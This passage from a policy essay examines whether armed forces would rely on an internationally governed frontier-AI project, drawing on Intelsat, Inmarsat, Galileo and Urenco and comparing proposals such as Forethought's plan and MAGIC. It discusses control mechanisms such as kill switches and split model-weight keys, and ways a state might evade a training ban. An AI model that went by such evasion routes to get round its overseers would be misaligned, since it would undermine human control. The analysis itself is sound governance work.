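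Two percent may be a reasonable guess for a close ally of the United States, but it is far too low for some countries at war. Ukraine reportedly lost some American satellite or intelligence support three times in about four years. The last two interruptions ended within about ten days, so only a substitute that was already running would have helped. A state can also lower p by contracting with several suppliers, as the Pentagon has done, although that does not help if they all answer to the same government. The reserve may itself lower p, because a supplier gains less from refusing a customer that has an alternative.

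The expected loss is a poor guide when defeat is possible. A government that fears losing a war, or its independence, may pay many times the expected loss to avoid it, much as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim. The rule also leaves out how rivals react. They cannot easily tell a model kept in reserve from one meant for an attack, and if they build their own in response, the first state may end up less safe.

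### Whether months matter in war

The value of q depends on how much worse the substitute is at what the military needs. By Edwards and Emberson's measure, the four-month lag is similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla found that open and closed models could both complete tasks that would take a person less than about eight hours. Closed models could also complete tasks of 8 to 12 hours, which open models managed about four months later. A military would lose little by using the older model for much of its staff work, such as translating manuals or drafting orders.

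A lag also matters less on a drone, because its onboard computer is too small to run the largest models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models that fit on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year or less. A force without a frontier supplier could therefore still equip its drones fairly well.

Cyber operations are the strongest argument that a lead of a few months matters. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview, which Fasano and colleagues describe as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits entirely on its own. Selected defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before an openly available model with similar abilities arrived about five months later. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its lead was valuable, and the figure counts vulnerabilities found, not fixed.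 Still, an attacker with the same lead could have found many of them while nobody else knew they existed.

The later model was still dangerous. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. Bogaart and colleagues report that the same researchers could not repeat this with Chrome. A military with a lagging model might therefore get into one enemy system and fail completely against another, which makes q hard to estimate in advance.

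A military can lose its lead by adopting models slowly. A force that took nine months to approve a frontier model would be using older technology than one that installed Kimi within a month of its release. But the published lags cover only publicly available models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so a military with early access to unreleased models could be further ahead than the published lags. The same lag would also mean a larger gap in ability if AI began to improve faster.

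### How a ban on outside training would change the sum

Some plans for a joint project, including Forethought's, would ban frontier training anywhere else. A ban would raise C, because a state would have to hide its programme or accept sanctions. A new programme would be hard to hide because nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan, and Epoch AI used customs records to trace where they went, as 何 reports. But a military that already owned a large cluster for running models could switch it to training without importing anything.

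The ban would also reduce q. Nobody outside the project could legally release a new frontier model, so downloaded weights would fall further behind each month, and national companies would have fewer leading developers to learn from. But those weights would still work, and fine-tuning them takes so little computing that inspectors would struggle to detect it. Fine-tuning downloaded weights, the cheapest route, would therefore probably survive the ban, though with worse and worse results.

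At the same time, p could rise, because a customer that the project refused would have nowhere else to go. If, to use invented numbers again, a ban cut q from 0.5 to 0.2 but raised p from 2 to 10 percent, the left side of the rule would rise from $5 billion to $10 billion, so a much worse substitute would be worth twice as much. Whether states kept to the ban would then depend on how much it raised their costs and whether the project could convince them that it would rarely refuse them. The United States would be the hardest case. It has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power and could train a model without importing another chip, so the ban would hold there only as long as the US government supported it.

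## International suppliers that militaries have used or avoided

Premise 3 is that an internationally governed supplier cannot give a military the control it wants. No such supplier of frontier AI exists yet, so the evidence must come from other technologies. Intelsat and Inmarsat sold satellite communications, Galileo provides satellite navigation, and Urenco enriches uranium. Several states have governed each of these suppliers, and armed forces have wanted what they provide.

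### Intelsat

Intelsat began in 1964 as a consortium and got its permanent form from a treaty opened for signature in Washington in August 1971. It owned satellites that carried telephone calls, data and television between continents. Members paid for the satellites roughly in proportion to their use, and votes on the Board of Governors mostly followed investment, but no governor could cast more than 40 percent of the votes (United Nations Treaty Series, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization*, 1981). An important decision needed either four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all the governors except three, however few votes they had. A member with 40 percent could therefore decide nothing alone, but the others could overrule it only if nearly all of them agreed. Forethought's proposed "Intelsat for AGI" would concentrate votes more, giving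 the United States 52 percent.

Intelsat's treaty ruled out military purposes only for "specialized" services, such as navigation, weather observation and space research. Telephone calls, data transmission and leased circuits counted as "public" services, which the exclusion did not cover, so an army could use Intelsat to phone a base overseas.

Members also kept the right to build military satellites, because the agreement entirely exempted those "solely for national security purposes". A member that wanted its own satellites for ordinary international traffic first had to consult Intelsat, partly to avoid doing it "significant economic harm". States could join Intelsat without giving up any military freedom, whereas members of Forethought's project would agree to ban frontier training anywhere else.

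The Pentagon had considered relying on a shared satellite system. In October 1963 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, paused the Air Force's satellite programme while his department tried to rent capacity from Comsat, the new American company that would later represent the United States in Intelsat. The following March, American officials took a plan for a joint commercial and military system to London, Paris, Bonn and Rome. *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State*, written at the time, reported that a European conference on satellites discussed the plan briefly and judged it a "political non-starter". Sweden and Austria, which were neutral, reportedly said they could not join a system if half of it was reserved for American forces.

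In 1964, some prospective members of an international supplier would not accept the military as a customer. A joint AI project that included neutral states or rivals of the United States could meet the same objection. Premise 3 does not cover this problem, because it concerns whether a military would accept an international supplier.

The talks with Comsat ended that summer. The Space Review's *When second best is good enough* attributes the failure mainly to military requirements that commercial providers could not meet, particularly for secure communications. An all-American commercial network would have had the same shortcomings, so the episode is weak evidence that the Pentagon objected to international governance itself.

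The Air Force launched its first seven operational communications satellites in June 1966, about two years after the talks broke down. They weighed 45 kilograms each and were so simple that the manufacturer could build one every four days. They could not receive commands from the ground, which made it hard for the Soviet Union to tamper with them. According to the US Space Force, four launches put 26 of these satellites in orbit. From 1967 they linked American forces in Vietnam directly to Washington and carried reconnaissance photographs to analysts there. American forces in the Pacific also used commercial satellites, but for administration and logistics.

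In July 1967 President Lyndon Johnson approved a policy that made this division official. *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (Rostow, 1967) called for the government to use commercial satellites for general communications wherever they were available at a reasonable cost, and to keep a separate defence system for "unique and vital" security needs. The policy also encouraged selected allies to share the American defence system instead of building their own, and let Washington withhold satellite technology from countries whose plans conflicted with the policy.

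Some allies built their own systems anyway. By the Gulf War of 1990–91, Britain had its Skynet satellites and NATO had a military system too. NATO's satellites pose a problem for premise 3, because the member states' militaries evidently accepted international ownership when the owners were allies and the system was meant for military use from the start.

Coalition forces also used Intelsat heavily in that war, even though Iraq had joined the organisation in 1973. An adversary's membership mattered little when it had only a small share of the votes and the military was buying an ordinary service. However, Bedrosian, Cesar and colleagues (1993), in *Tactical Satellite Orbital Simulation and Requirements Study*, warn against drawing strong conclusions from how well satellite communications worked, because Iraq did not try to jam the satellites and the coalition had six undisturbed months to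 set up its network. They expected determined jamming to degrade commercial systems significantly.

### Inmarsat

Inmarsat had a much broader restriction. It began in 1979 as the International Maritime Satellite Organization to improve communications with ships, especially for distress and safety. Its founding convention required it to "act exclusively for peaceful purposes" and made no exception for ordinary telephone calls.

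By 1995 Inmarsat had 79 member states, but private companies held about 60 percent of the investment. *Recent Developments at Inmarsat* (Auckenthaler, 1995), written by Inmarsat's general counsel, describes a council of 22 representatives whose votes depended on how much their countries or companies had invested, which meant that a few large investors could together block a decision. The Soviet Union was a founding member, so any American warship that used Inmarsat during the Cold War used a service that its main adversary helped to govern.

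The US Navy still used Inmarsat. In 1989 it had a small number of receive-only terminals, which picked up signals from American merchant ships. *The Future Use of DSCS and Commercial Satellites in the U.S. Navy* (Zoppa, 1994) reports that the Navy added more than 50 full terminals during the Gulf War and had over 200 by 1994. Ships used them for supply messages, faxes, television news and encrypted calls, freeing military circuits for other work.

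The Navy and Inmarsat disagreed about what "peaceful purposes" meant. Inmarsat held that a ship involved in armed conflict could use the system only for distress and safety calls and other humanitarian purposes. The Navy thought the clause allowed any military activity consistent with the United Nations Charter. Under that reading the clause restricts very little, because governments almost always say their own wars are lawful. Zoppa, an Army captain who wrote the study as a master's thesis, reported that Inmarsat had not enforced its position.

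Inmarsat then relaxed its interpretation of the treaty, and by 1995 it allowed forces acting under the United Nations Security Council to use the system even in combat. The Security Council had authorised the war against Iraq, so the new interpretation would probably have covered much of what the Navy had done in the Gulf. It also avoided the need to amend the treaty, which could be slow. An earlier amendment, on service to aircraft, had taken four years to ratify. Auckenthaler does not explain why Inmarsat changed its interpretation, but the timing suggests that it was adapting its rules to how customers already used the system.

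But the Navy did not make Inmarsat its main system. Zoppa recommended that it use both civilian networks to carry extra traffic in a crisis and keep protected military circuits for communications that had to survive jamming. One drawback of the civilian networks was that the Navy had less control over them. To keep one of Intelsat's steerable beams on a moving ship, the Navy would have had to tell the operator where the ship was going. When the fighting started in the Gulf War, the operators of a ground station in Saudi Arabia abandoned it. Contracting was also slow, and leasing a large circuit took between 21 and 230 days.

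Intelsat offered the Navy much more capacity than the military system did. In a trial on the aircraft carrier *George Washington*, it sent about 1.5 megabits a second to a single ship, while all the Navy's ships in an ocean region shared about a third of that on the Pentagon's satellites. The Navy had good reason to give up some control for that much capacity, as long as it could send its most important messages another way.

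Both organisations later sold off their commercial businesses, Inmarsat in 1999 and Intelsat in 2001. Lyall (2004) had reservations about this change. A small treaty body still oversees Inmarsat's former safety services, and its convention still requires it to act "exclusively for peaceful purposes" (IMSO, 2024). Meanwhile, Inmarsat Government, the privatised company's arm for government customers, advertises a $578 million contract with the US Navy, under which it is replacing terminals on the Military Sealift Command's ships, which mostly carry supplies.

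### Galileo

Guided weapons, aircraft and ships all depend on navigation, so the Galileo satellite navigation system is a harder test of whether militaries will trust an international supplier with something essential.

Galileo is the European Union's satellite navigation system. The European Commission manages it, an EU space agency runs its services, and member governments set its security rules. Under EU law it is a civilian system under civilian control, but it has a Public Regulated Service, an encrypted signal that is harder to jam or fake than the open one. A 2011 law gives every member state unlimited and uninterrupted access to this signal worldwide. Each government decides which of its own users may have access, and these can include its armed forces.

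European governments keep authority over use, one of the six parts of control described earlier, and have a legal guarantee of continuity. Their armed forces therefore don't have to rely on a generous reading of a peaceful-purposes clause, as the US Navy did with Inmarsat. Despite this guarantee, EU governments can jointly restrict the service if it threatens the Union's security. They normally need unanimity to do so, which would give a member a good chance of blocking a restriction aimed at itself.

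European militaries still use the American Global Positioning System (GPS) alongside Galileo. France, for example, has paid for military receivers that combine the two. In July 2019, a fault in Galileo's ground equipment interrupted its navigation services for about six days. A force that depended on Galileo alone would have lost its position fixes, just as it would have if the service had been cut off for political reasons.

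Britain lost its guaranteed access to Galileo's encrypted signal when it left the EU. It had contributed about £1.2 billion to the programme, and British companies had built important parts of the satellites. In 2018 the Commission began to exclude Britain from the secure side of Galileo, arguing that a country outside the EU could not have a member's rights. Non-members could negotiate for access to the encrypted signal, but Britain also wanted a role in its design and security, and contracts for British companies. At the end of that year the prime minister, Theresa May, announced that British forces would not use Galileo because they could not depend on a system Britain could not be sure of.

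The government had already set aside £92 million to study a British navigation system, which it expected to cost between £3 billion and £5 billion. It dropped the plan in September 2020 and began to look at cheaper combinations of technologies. British forces still had access to GPS's encrypted military signal. Under the earlier rule for keeping a substitute in reserve, a national system would have prevented little extra loss while GPS was working, so the chance that Washington might one day deny Britain access would have had to justify the whole cost.

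Britain refused to rely on Galileo without a say in it, but continued to rely on GPS, in which it has no vote. Decades of military cooperation probably made the American system seem safer, and Britain cared more about trusting the supplier than about having a formal share in its governance. A country's military could likewise choose a single ally's AI over an international project's, even if the project offered the country a seat on its board.

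### Urenco

Urenco is the best historical support for premise 3. The company enriches uranium, which means it raises the proportion of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need low-enriched uranium, and nuclear weapons generally need much higher enrichment. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany created Urenco under the Treaty of Almelo, signed in 1970. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company, and German utilities own the rest. A committee of the three governments supervises it and must make decisions unanimously.

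The treaty bars Urenco from producing weapons-grade uranium for bombs. A 1992 agreement with the United States also limits Urenco's technology, and the uranium it enriches there, to peaceful, non-explosive uses. The company later built a plant in New Mexico, which is now the main source of commercial enrichment on American soil. American power companies can buy from it without difficulty.

The United States uses tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, to boost the explosive power of its nuclear warheads. Half of any stock decays in about 12 years, so the country has to keep making more. It does so at civilian power reactors in Tennessee by putting special rods among the fuel. The fuel is ordinary low-enriched uranium and never goes into a warhead, but the US government's position has been that fuel for this purpose must be free of peaceful-use commitments. On that view, it cannot come from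 Urenco, even from the company's plant in New Mexico.

It is open to dispute how much of this restriction comes from the treaty, because the uranium is used to make an ingredient of the weapon but does not become part of it. In 2014 GAO recommended that the agencies involved review the American position. The Energy Department kept to a strict reading of Urenco's clause, whereas the Navy had chosen the most permissive reading of Inmarsat's. Part of the reason may be that the United States has long wanted other countries to keep civilian nuclear materials separate from weapons, and would find it harder to insist on this if its own practice were less strict.

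The last American plant using American enrichment technology closed in 2013. Since then, the government has met the need by diluting highly enriched uranium left over from the Cold War, which it expects to last into the 2040s. In September 2025 it awarded BWXT, a nuclear manufacturer, a contract worth about $1.5 billion for a pilot enrichment plant in Tennessee that would eventually lead to a full domestic source for defence needs. The United States had enriched its own uranium since the Second World War, so its wish for a national supply did not come from Urenco's terms, but those terms meant that a working plant run by close allies on American soil could not satisfy it.

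### What the cases have in common

| Supplier | Who governed it | Rule on military use | What armed forces did | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Over 120 states by 1992, with votes mostly by investment | No military "specialized" services; ordinary calls and leased circuits allowed | Leased ordinary circuits | American, British and NATO military satellites |
| Inmarsat | 79 states by 1995, with votes by investment | "Exclusively for peaceful purposes" | The US Navy installed over 200 terminals | The same military satellites |
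| Galileo | EU institutions and member governments | An encrypted service for any users that member governments authorise | Used it together with GPS | Britain planned one, then dropped it and relied on GPS |
| Urenco | Three governments acting unanimously | Peaceful, non-explosive uses | The United States kept it out of tritium production | Diluted Cold War stocks, then a pilot plant |

Militaries, or the civilian side of the same government, used Intelsat, Inmarsat and Urenco for ordinary work and kept a national source for what they could not do without. The Pentagon wanted its own satellites largely because they resisted jamming and interception, and it would have wanted them even if Comsat had owned every commercial satellite outright. The supplier's rules were the main reason for keeping a national source only in Urenco's case, so not all three cases are evidence that militaries reject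 international governance.

Galileo doesn't fit this division. Its members' forces may use it for essential tasks, including combat, and the EU designed one of its services for governments with such tasks in mind. Premise 3 is false if it means that no internationally governed body can provide what a military needs. Galileo and NATO's satellites suggest that one can, if its members are friendly and its rules openly allow military use. But the forces using Galileo have also had GPS as a backup, so their use of Galileo doesn't show that a military would rely entirely on an international supplier.

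A joint AI project that included both the United States and China would have neither advantage. Its members would be rivals, and if it stayed strictly civilian, it would exclude or heavily restrict military users. It would be more like Urenco than Galileo, but no Urenco government would have accepted such a membership for a sensitive technology.

### How AI differs

The older suppliers could separate civilian products from military ones fairly easily. Intelsat's founders distinguished a telephone circuit from a navigation service, Galileo has an open signal and an encrypted one, and inspectors can measure how enriched a batch of uranium is. A frontier model has no such division, because the same copy can fill out a travel form, translate an intercepted message or rank targets, depending on what the customer types.

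An AI project could try to copy Intelsat's division between types of service by offering separate versions of its model to different users, as developers do with government versions. But a model good enough to plan a complicated supply operation would also be useful for planning an attack. The project could remove some specialised knowledge, such as how to design weapons, but the model would keep the general ability that makes it valuable to a military headquarters. A rule based on types of service would therefore either allow most military work or block much harmless work along with it.

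Frontier models also become outdated much faster than satellites or uranium stocks. The Pentagon's satellites of the 1960s had a planned life of three years and often lasted twice as long. Old uranium stocks can supply the American tritium programme for decades, so the government could wait 12 years after its last plant closed before ordering a pilot replacement. A stored copy of a frontier model can fall behind within months, so a military that wanted the newest version would need its supplier's cooperation far more often than a buyer of uranium does. Each new version would also give the supplier's members another chance to impose conditions.

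The largest difference is that a model can be trained to refuse military requests, or filters can block them, because the model has to process the content of every request to answer it. A communications satellite relays messages without interpreting them, so Inmarsat might know that a terminal belonged to a warship but could not easily tell a request for spare parts from an order to fire, especially if the Navy had encrypted the message. Inmarsat would therefore have found its restriction hard to enforce, even if it had wanted to, and the Navy could easily accept it.

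A "peaceful purposes" clause could therefore have much more effect in an AI project's charter than it had in Inmarsat's. Navies used Inmarsat despite the clause because they could interpret it themselves and send what they liked. An AI supplier could build its own interpretation into the product. Unless a military held the weights and could retrain the model, it would have to persuade the project's members to change the restriction.

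## What joint AI projects would offer a military, and what follows for racing

How hard it would be to change such a restriction depends on the project's voting rules and on who holds the weights. Several groups of researchers have published designs that cover both. Most contain very little about members' armed forces, so a defence ministry would have to infer its position from rules written for other purposes.

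### What four proposals say about military use

Forethought calls its plan "Intelsat for AGI". It uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, four countries the chip industry depends on. They would hire one or more existing companies to build the models.

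The draft treaty has no clause on members' armed forces, but two passages in the plan come close to addressing them. One of the project's aims is to prevent "destructive or destabilising applications". Countries outside the project that keep to the limits on training would receive a promise that nobody will use AI to violate their sovereignty. An AI-assisted American strike on such a country might break that promise, but a strike on a country that had ignored the limits would not.

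Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of mid-sized "bridge powers" that leaves out the United States and China and explicitly promises to strengthen its members' military capabilities. The founders would still have to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally, release them openly or combine these methods. If a central body ran them, a member's army would have the kind of revocable access that the paper tells defence planners to avoid.

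A third plan is for a European-led laboratory whose founders would include Britain, Switzerland and Canada. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) puts its cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. The laboratory would release the weights of its early models openly. Once models became too risky for that, it would license the weights to vetted firms, and it would offer the most dangerous models only as a service from its own machines. A military would therefore have less control over the models as they improved, and would probably lose access to the weights of the best cyber models first. The access rules don't mention armed forces, but they let the board restrict a member's access to sensitive technology for misconduct, which could include obstructing the project's mission.

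The oldest and strictest of the four plans is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, in which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single facility, cut off from the internet, as the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The facility would start with narrow systems for scientific problems and share the results with members. The plan has no rule on military use, and armies could keep their own narrow systems, such as software that recognises vehicles in drone footage. *Taking control* (2023), which sets out the same idea, would also have the facility prevent others from developing advanced AI illegally, so it would act against an army with its own frontier model rather than supply it.

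The table applies the six parts of sovereign control to each plan, from the point of view of a member's armed forces.

| Part | Intelsat for AGI | Bridge powers | CERN for AI | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority over use | Weak for most members; uncertain for the United States | Unclear: founders would set the licence terms | Unclear | Weak: the facility decides what leaves it |
| Continuity | Weak: other founders could lock or switch off the model | Strong if members hold the weights | Strong for released weights, weak for a service | Weak: everything depends on one site |
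| Trust in behaviour | Fairly strong: members vote on how the model should behave | Fairly strong: reliability is a main aim | Fairly strong: the laboratory would study how models reach decisions | Strong if its designs work, but few members would see the research |
| Secrecy | Weak: the model runs in shared data centres | Depends on who runs the model | Strong for released weights, weak for a service | Unclear |
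| Freedom to modify | Weak: no member holds the whole model | Depends on the licence | Strong for released weights, none for a service | None |
| Renewal | Strong while members agree | Moderate: it may trail the frontier and needs American chips | Moderate, for the same reasons | Weak: work stops until a design looks safe |

A joint project could clearly do better than a company in only one respect, which is giving a military reason to trust how the AI will behave. The Pentagon complained that Claude was a "black box" from a supplier it distrusted. A member of a joint project could send its own experts to watch the training, and under Forethought's plan it would vote on constraints meant to stop the AI being loyal to any one country. A general would probably welcome access to the training more than a vote on the constraints.

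### An American deployment under Forethought's rules

If the Pentagon wanted the project's newest model for planning strikes, deploying it would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, because Forethought treats deployment as a major decision.

The United States has 52 percent of the votes, and the other eight founders share 15 percent. Another 10 percent is reserved for countries in good standing, and other countries and companies can buy the remaining 23 percent. If all the founders vote together, they have 67 percent, just over the two-thirds (66.7 percent) the United States needs. If the eight have equal shares of about 1.9 percent and one of them refuses, the total drops to 65.1 percent, and the United States has to find support outside the founding group.

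Even with enough votes, the deployment would need the support of six of the nine founders, so Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand could together block it with about 7.5 percent of the votes.

Two technical safeguards would back up the vote. Forethought would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that two-thirds of the founders would be needed to unlock them. It mentions Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it but any smaller number reveals nothing. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. If each could use the switches alone, one ally could stop the model in the middle of an American operation. Forethought concedes in a footnote to *An international project to develop AGI* that the United States might not accept this, and suggests letting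 each founder destroy only its own share of the chips.

| Step | Who could stop the Pentagon under the full plan | What the draft treaty says |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on deployment | Members with more than a third of the votes | The same rule |
| Founders' agreement | Any four founders | No such requirement |
| Unlocking the weights | Any four founders | Nothing |
| Running the model | Perhaps any one founder, with a kill switch | Nothing |

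The draft treaty therefore favors the Pentagon much more than the plan it is supposed to carry out. It may even make the other members' votes irrelevant, because companies can buy shares but cannot vote them. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, only 77 percent of the shares would carry votes. The American 52 percent would then amount to 67.5 percent of the votes, enough for the United States to pass every major decision alone. Forethought's summary gives the United States 52 percent of the votes, so this is probably a drafting mistake, but a government's lawyers would notice it.

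The treaty may also leave the United States other ways to get AI for its military. The list of major decisions includes "when to deploy a model" but not who may use it. Once the members had approved a model for civilian customers, the United States might be able to add the Pentagon by simple majority, which it has on its own. The treaty also lets members train large models outside the project if the project approves and can check that the models won't automate AI research. This approval isn't on the list of major decisions either, so the United States could perhaps authorise its own military training run and then block any attempt to punish it, because enforcement needs two-thirds of the votes and the other members have at most 48 percent.

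For the same reason, no other member could get a model deployed over American objections. The British Ministry of Defence would have a vote in the project, which it doesn't have at Anthropic or Google, but the US government could still block deployments.

If the members closed these gaps, the Pentagon would face a much stronger veto than the one it refused from Anthropic. Anthropic ruled out only two uses and had no technical means of enforcing its contract, and the Pentagon could replace it. Four allies could block every use of the project's model by withholding their pieces of the key, and the Pentagon would have no rival supplier. A president who objects to a company's veto is unlikely to prefer one shared by Germany and Japan, even though their governments are elected.

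### A civilian project alongside national military programmes

A project could avoid this quarrel by serving only civilians and leaving armies free to build or buy whatever they liked, as Intelsat did with satellites. Defence ministries would have little reason to object, because they would give up nothing, but they would also have little reason to stop racing.

A race between military programmes would affect the civilian project too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that racing cuts the time available for making AI safe and diverts money and people from that work. A joint project is supposed to relieve this pressure by having a lead large enough to let it slow down. But if a military programme were close behind, the project would lose its lead if it paused for six months to investigate a dangerous model. It would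 have to keep racing or accept that armies would build the most capable models.

The Pentagon and the project would also compete for chips. The Defense Production Act mostly works by making companies fill government orders first, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield. If the Pentagon used the law to buy chips, the project might have to wait for its own.

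The project could have an advantage in recruiting, because many AI researchers dislike weapons work. Abecassis and colleagues expect a responsible international project to attract some of the best researchers. A drawback is that this could leave military programmes with fewer of the people who worry most about safety.

The project and the armed forces would still share some safety work, though most of it would come from the project. Commanders want models that follow orders, so a military would have good reason to adopt any published method for making models more reliable. It would be much less willing to report its own failures, because the reports could show an enemy where its systems were weak.

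A joint project would do little to increase trust between rivals. If China and the United States both joined, each could see the other's civilian researchers at work but not what its army did with the results. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles. An army could copy a new training method from the project within weeks, and neither side would know how far the other had got in using it.

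### A civilian project with a ban on outside training

A ban on frontier training elsewhere is meant to solve that problem. How much it would restrict a military depends on the threshold, which proposals usually set in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips carry out. Under MAGIC, Hausenloy and colleagues would prohibit training runs above about 10²⁴ FLOP and lower that limit as training methods improved. Belfield puts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 times the initial limit. Forethought's threshold is 10²⁷ FLOP, or 50 times what GPT-4 used. An army could therefore train a strong general-purpose model under Forethought's treaty without needing permission, but under MAGIC it could not repeat GPT-4's training run.

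A strict ban that held would slow the military race at the frontier more than any other design would. Competition would move to whatever remained legal, such as fine-tuning older models and building narrow systems for drones. States might also stockpile chips in case the ban collapsed.

MAGIC would enforce its ban mainly through cloud companies, which already track the size of their customers' computing jobs. That would not work well on an army that owned its computers. Hausenloy and colleagues also want member states to verify one another's compliance, which for an army would mean letting foreign inspectors into some of the world's most secret data centres.

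Safety researchers would gain the most from MAGIC. It could stop work whenever it could not show that a design was safe, without fearing that anyone would overtake it. Hausenloy and colleagues admit, though, that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one closed site. MAGIC's scientists would sign agreements not to do similar work after they left, so a military could not easily hire them.

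Trust in a joint project would depend almost entirely on inspection. A state that cheated successfully would have the only frontier model outside the project, a bigger advantage than a small lead in an open race. Its rivals would know this, so even a rumour of a secret programme might make them start their own.

This design would also require the greatest sacrifice from armed forces, which would lose both access to the best models and the right to build substitutes. The Pentagon would not accept two limits from a supplier it could replace, so it is very hard to imagine it accepting both losses unless its leaders feared the technology itself more than they feared China.

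### A project with a defence tier

The members could instead give their armed forces a separate service, as the European Union did with Galileo's encrypted signal. The project would adapt its models for military users, deliver the weights to national classified networks, and promise not to cut off a member in wartime. The plan by Petropoulos and colleagues already has an upper security tier open only to full members, although that tier is meant to protect sensitive research.

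This could work quite well among friendly countries. A member that believed the promise would see less need for its own reserve model, particularly if it could not afford a good one. Smaller members would gain most, while the United States would gain least because it can already buy from several developers.

Membership would be difficult to settle. Switzerland is on the European plan's list of founders, and it might object to arming its partners, much as neutral countries objected to a shared satellite system in 1964. Including China would be much harder. If the American and Chinese armies received the same model, neither would have to fear that the project had given the other a better one, but they would still compete through secret data, their own adaptations and the weapons they connected to it. Each government would also have to explain to its public why it was paying to improve the other's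 army. If China stayed out, it would see the tier as a joint weapons programme attached to a laboratory.

The tier would also complicate recruitment. According to Belfield, strict government security can include checks on citizenship and family abroad, limits on travel, and working in windowless rooms. A project hoping to recruit worldwide would have to exclude many people from its most advanced work. In a war, the members' forces might want most of the computing power at once, and civilian users would probably have to wait.

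The main safety benefit is that the project's own testers could examine military models. But *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that using general-purpose models for defence is heading for a race to the bottom on safety thresholds. Defence customers might press the project to accept risks it would refuse in a model for a hospital. If the military and hospital versions came from the same base model, a fault the project tolerated for the army could also appear in the hospital's version.

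### An allied project that serves defence openly

Belfield proposes a US-led project with allied governments and companies, which is closer to what the Pentagon might accept. It would be modelled on the programme that developed the F-35. Allies would share the costs and contribute chips, energy and researchers. The American government would make the decisions, get first access and benefit most in defence, while allies would be "notified or consulted". Allies could use the models over a network, or licensed bodies in each country could hold the weights, under monitoring to prevent copying and some kinds of fine-tuning.

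Allied forces would depend on Washington much as F-35 buyers do, and most of those buyers have accepted that dependence. Belfield argues for excluding China because the risk of espionage would be too high.

This design would pool computing power more thoroughly than the others. The allies include the main producers of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the project first, and perhaps only to the project, so private developers would have to join it or work with older hardware. Civilian and military programmes would no longer bid against each other. The allies could also share safety research and tests with each other.

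Belfield expects a clear lead to reduce the pressure to cut corners, but that would depend on how China responded. Belfield thinks a rival that could not catch up would have to accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten action, which might range from sanctions to physical attacks. Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet appear to be racing towards AI far beyond human ability, but might feel compelled to if it believed the United States was. An openly military project by most of the world's chip producers would be strong evidence that the United States was racing, and so could start the race the project was meant to win.

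Belfield argues that China would have less reason to fear a surprise attack from a joint project than from a purely national one, which could hide much more. An American president would find it hard to bring allies and companies into a secret plan. A joint project would also have to tell its members when a training run was due and what risks it carried, and it could pass some of this on to China in redacted form.

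But these allies have no formal vote. If Washington can deploy a model against their wishes, Beijing can infer very little from their membership about what Washington will do. Real allied vetoes would reassure Beijing more, but they would put the Pentagon back in the position it would have under Forethought's full plan. I doubt any voting rule could satisfy both the Pentagon and Beijing, because Beijing fears the freedom that the Pentagon demands.

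The bridge powers' partnership would openly supply defence technology, without an American veto. Its members' forces would depend less on Washington, but another group of states would be trying to reach the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues hope the partnership's example would encourage responsible development elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues worry instead that, with many developers, the least cautious one may determine the outcome for everybody.

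### If military racing continues anyway

If armies keep racing, the best argument for a joint project is that most of the pressure on developers comes from competition for customers and investors. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements were worth far less than the developers' commercial sales. If the leading companies stopped competing commercially, frontier AI might advance much more slowly, even if some military programmes continued. Armies that relied on adapting the project's older models would also move at the project's pace. A government that paid for its own frontier training would not be tied to that pace, but few could afford to do so.

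A project could also choose which capabilities to develop first. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* argues that such projects should speed up helpful capabilities relative to dangerous ones. For example, a project could use its best model to repair widely used software before armies had models that could break into it. This would be worth doing even if the armies had agreed to nothing.

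Rivals have cooperated in the middle of an arms race before. Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* gives the example of 1988, when the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested seismic methods for checking the size of each other's underground nuclear explosions. American and Chinese engineers might similarly develop ways to check what a data centre is doing. They could do this without building a frontier model together, so the example supports joint work on verification more than it supports a joint AI laboratory.

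The case that a joint project would be a distraction starts with the risk that it would speed up AI development. Forethought wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise carry out. It accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks the ability to slow down at the dangerous moments would be worth it. If a military rival is still close behind then, the project will have sped up AI and will not be able to slow down. Forethought's author has since become more hesitant about the idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to produce AI that does what people intend.

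A European project would have the opposite weakness. Its entire three-year budget is roughly what Anthropic alone now spends on computing in one year. It might give Europe better research and more independence, the main benefits its supporters promise, but it would be unlikely to make an American company or the Chinese army slow down. Ministers would also spend years negotiating over sites, shares and staff, time they might otherwise have used to negotiate limits.

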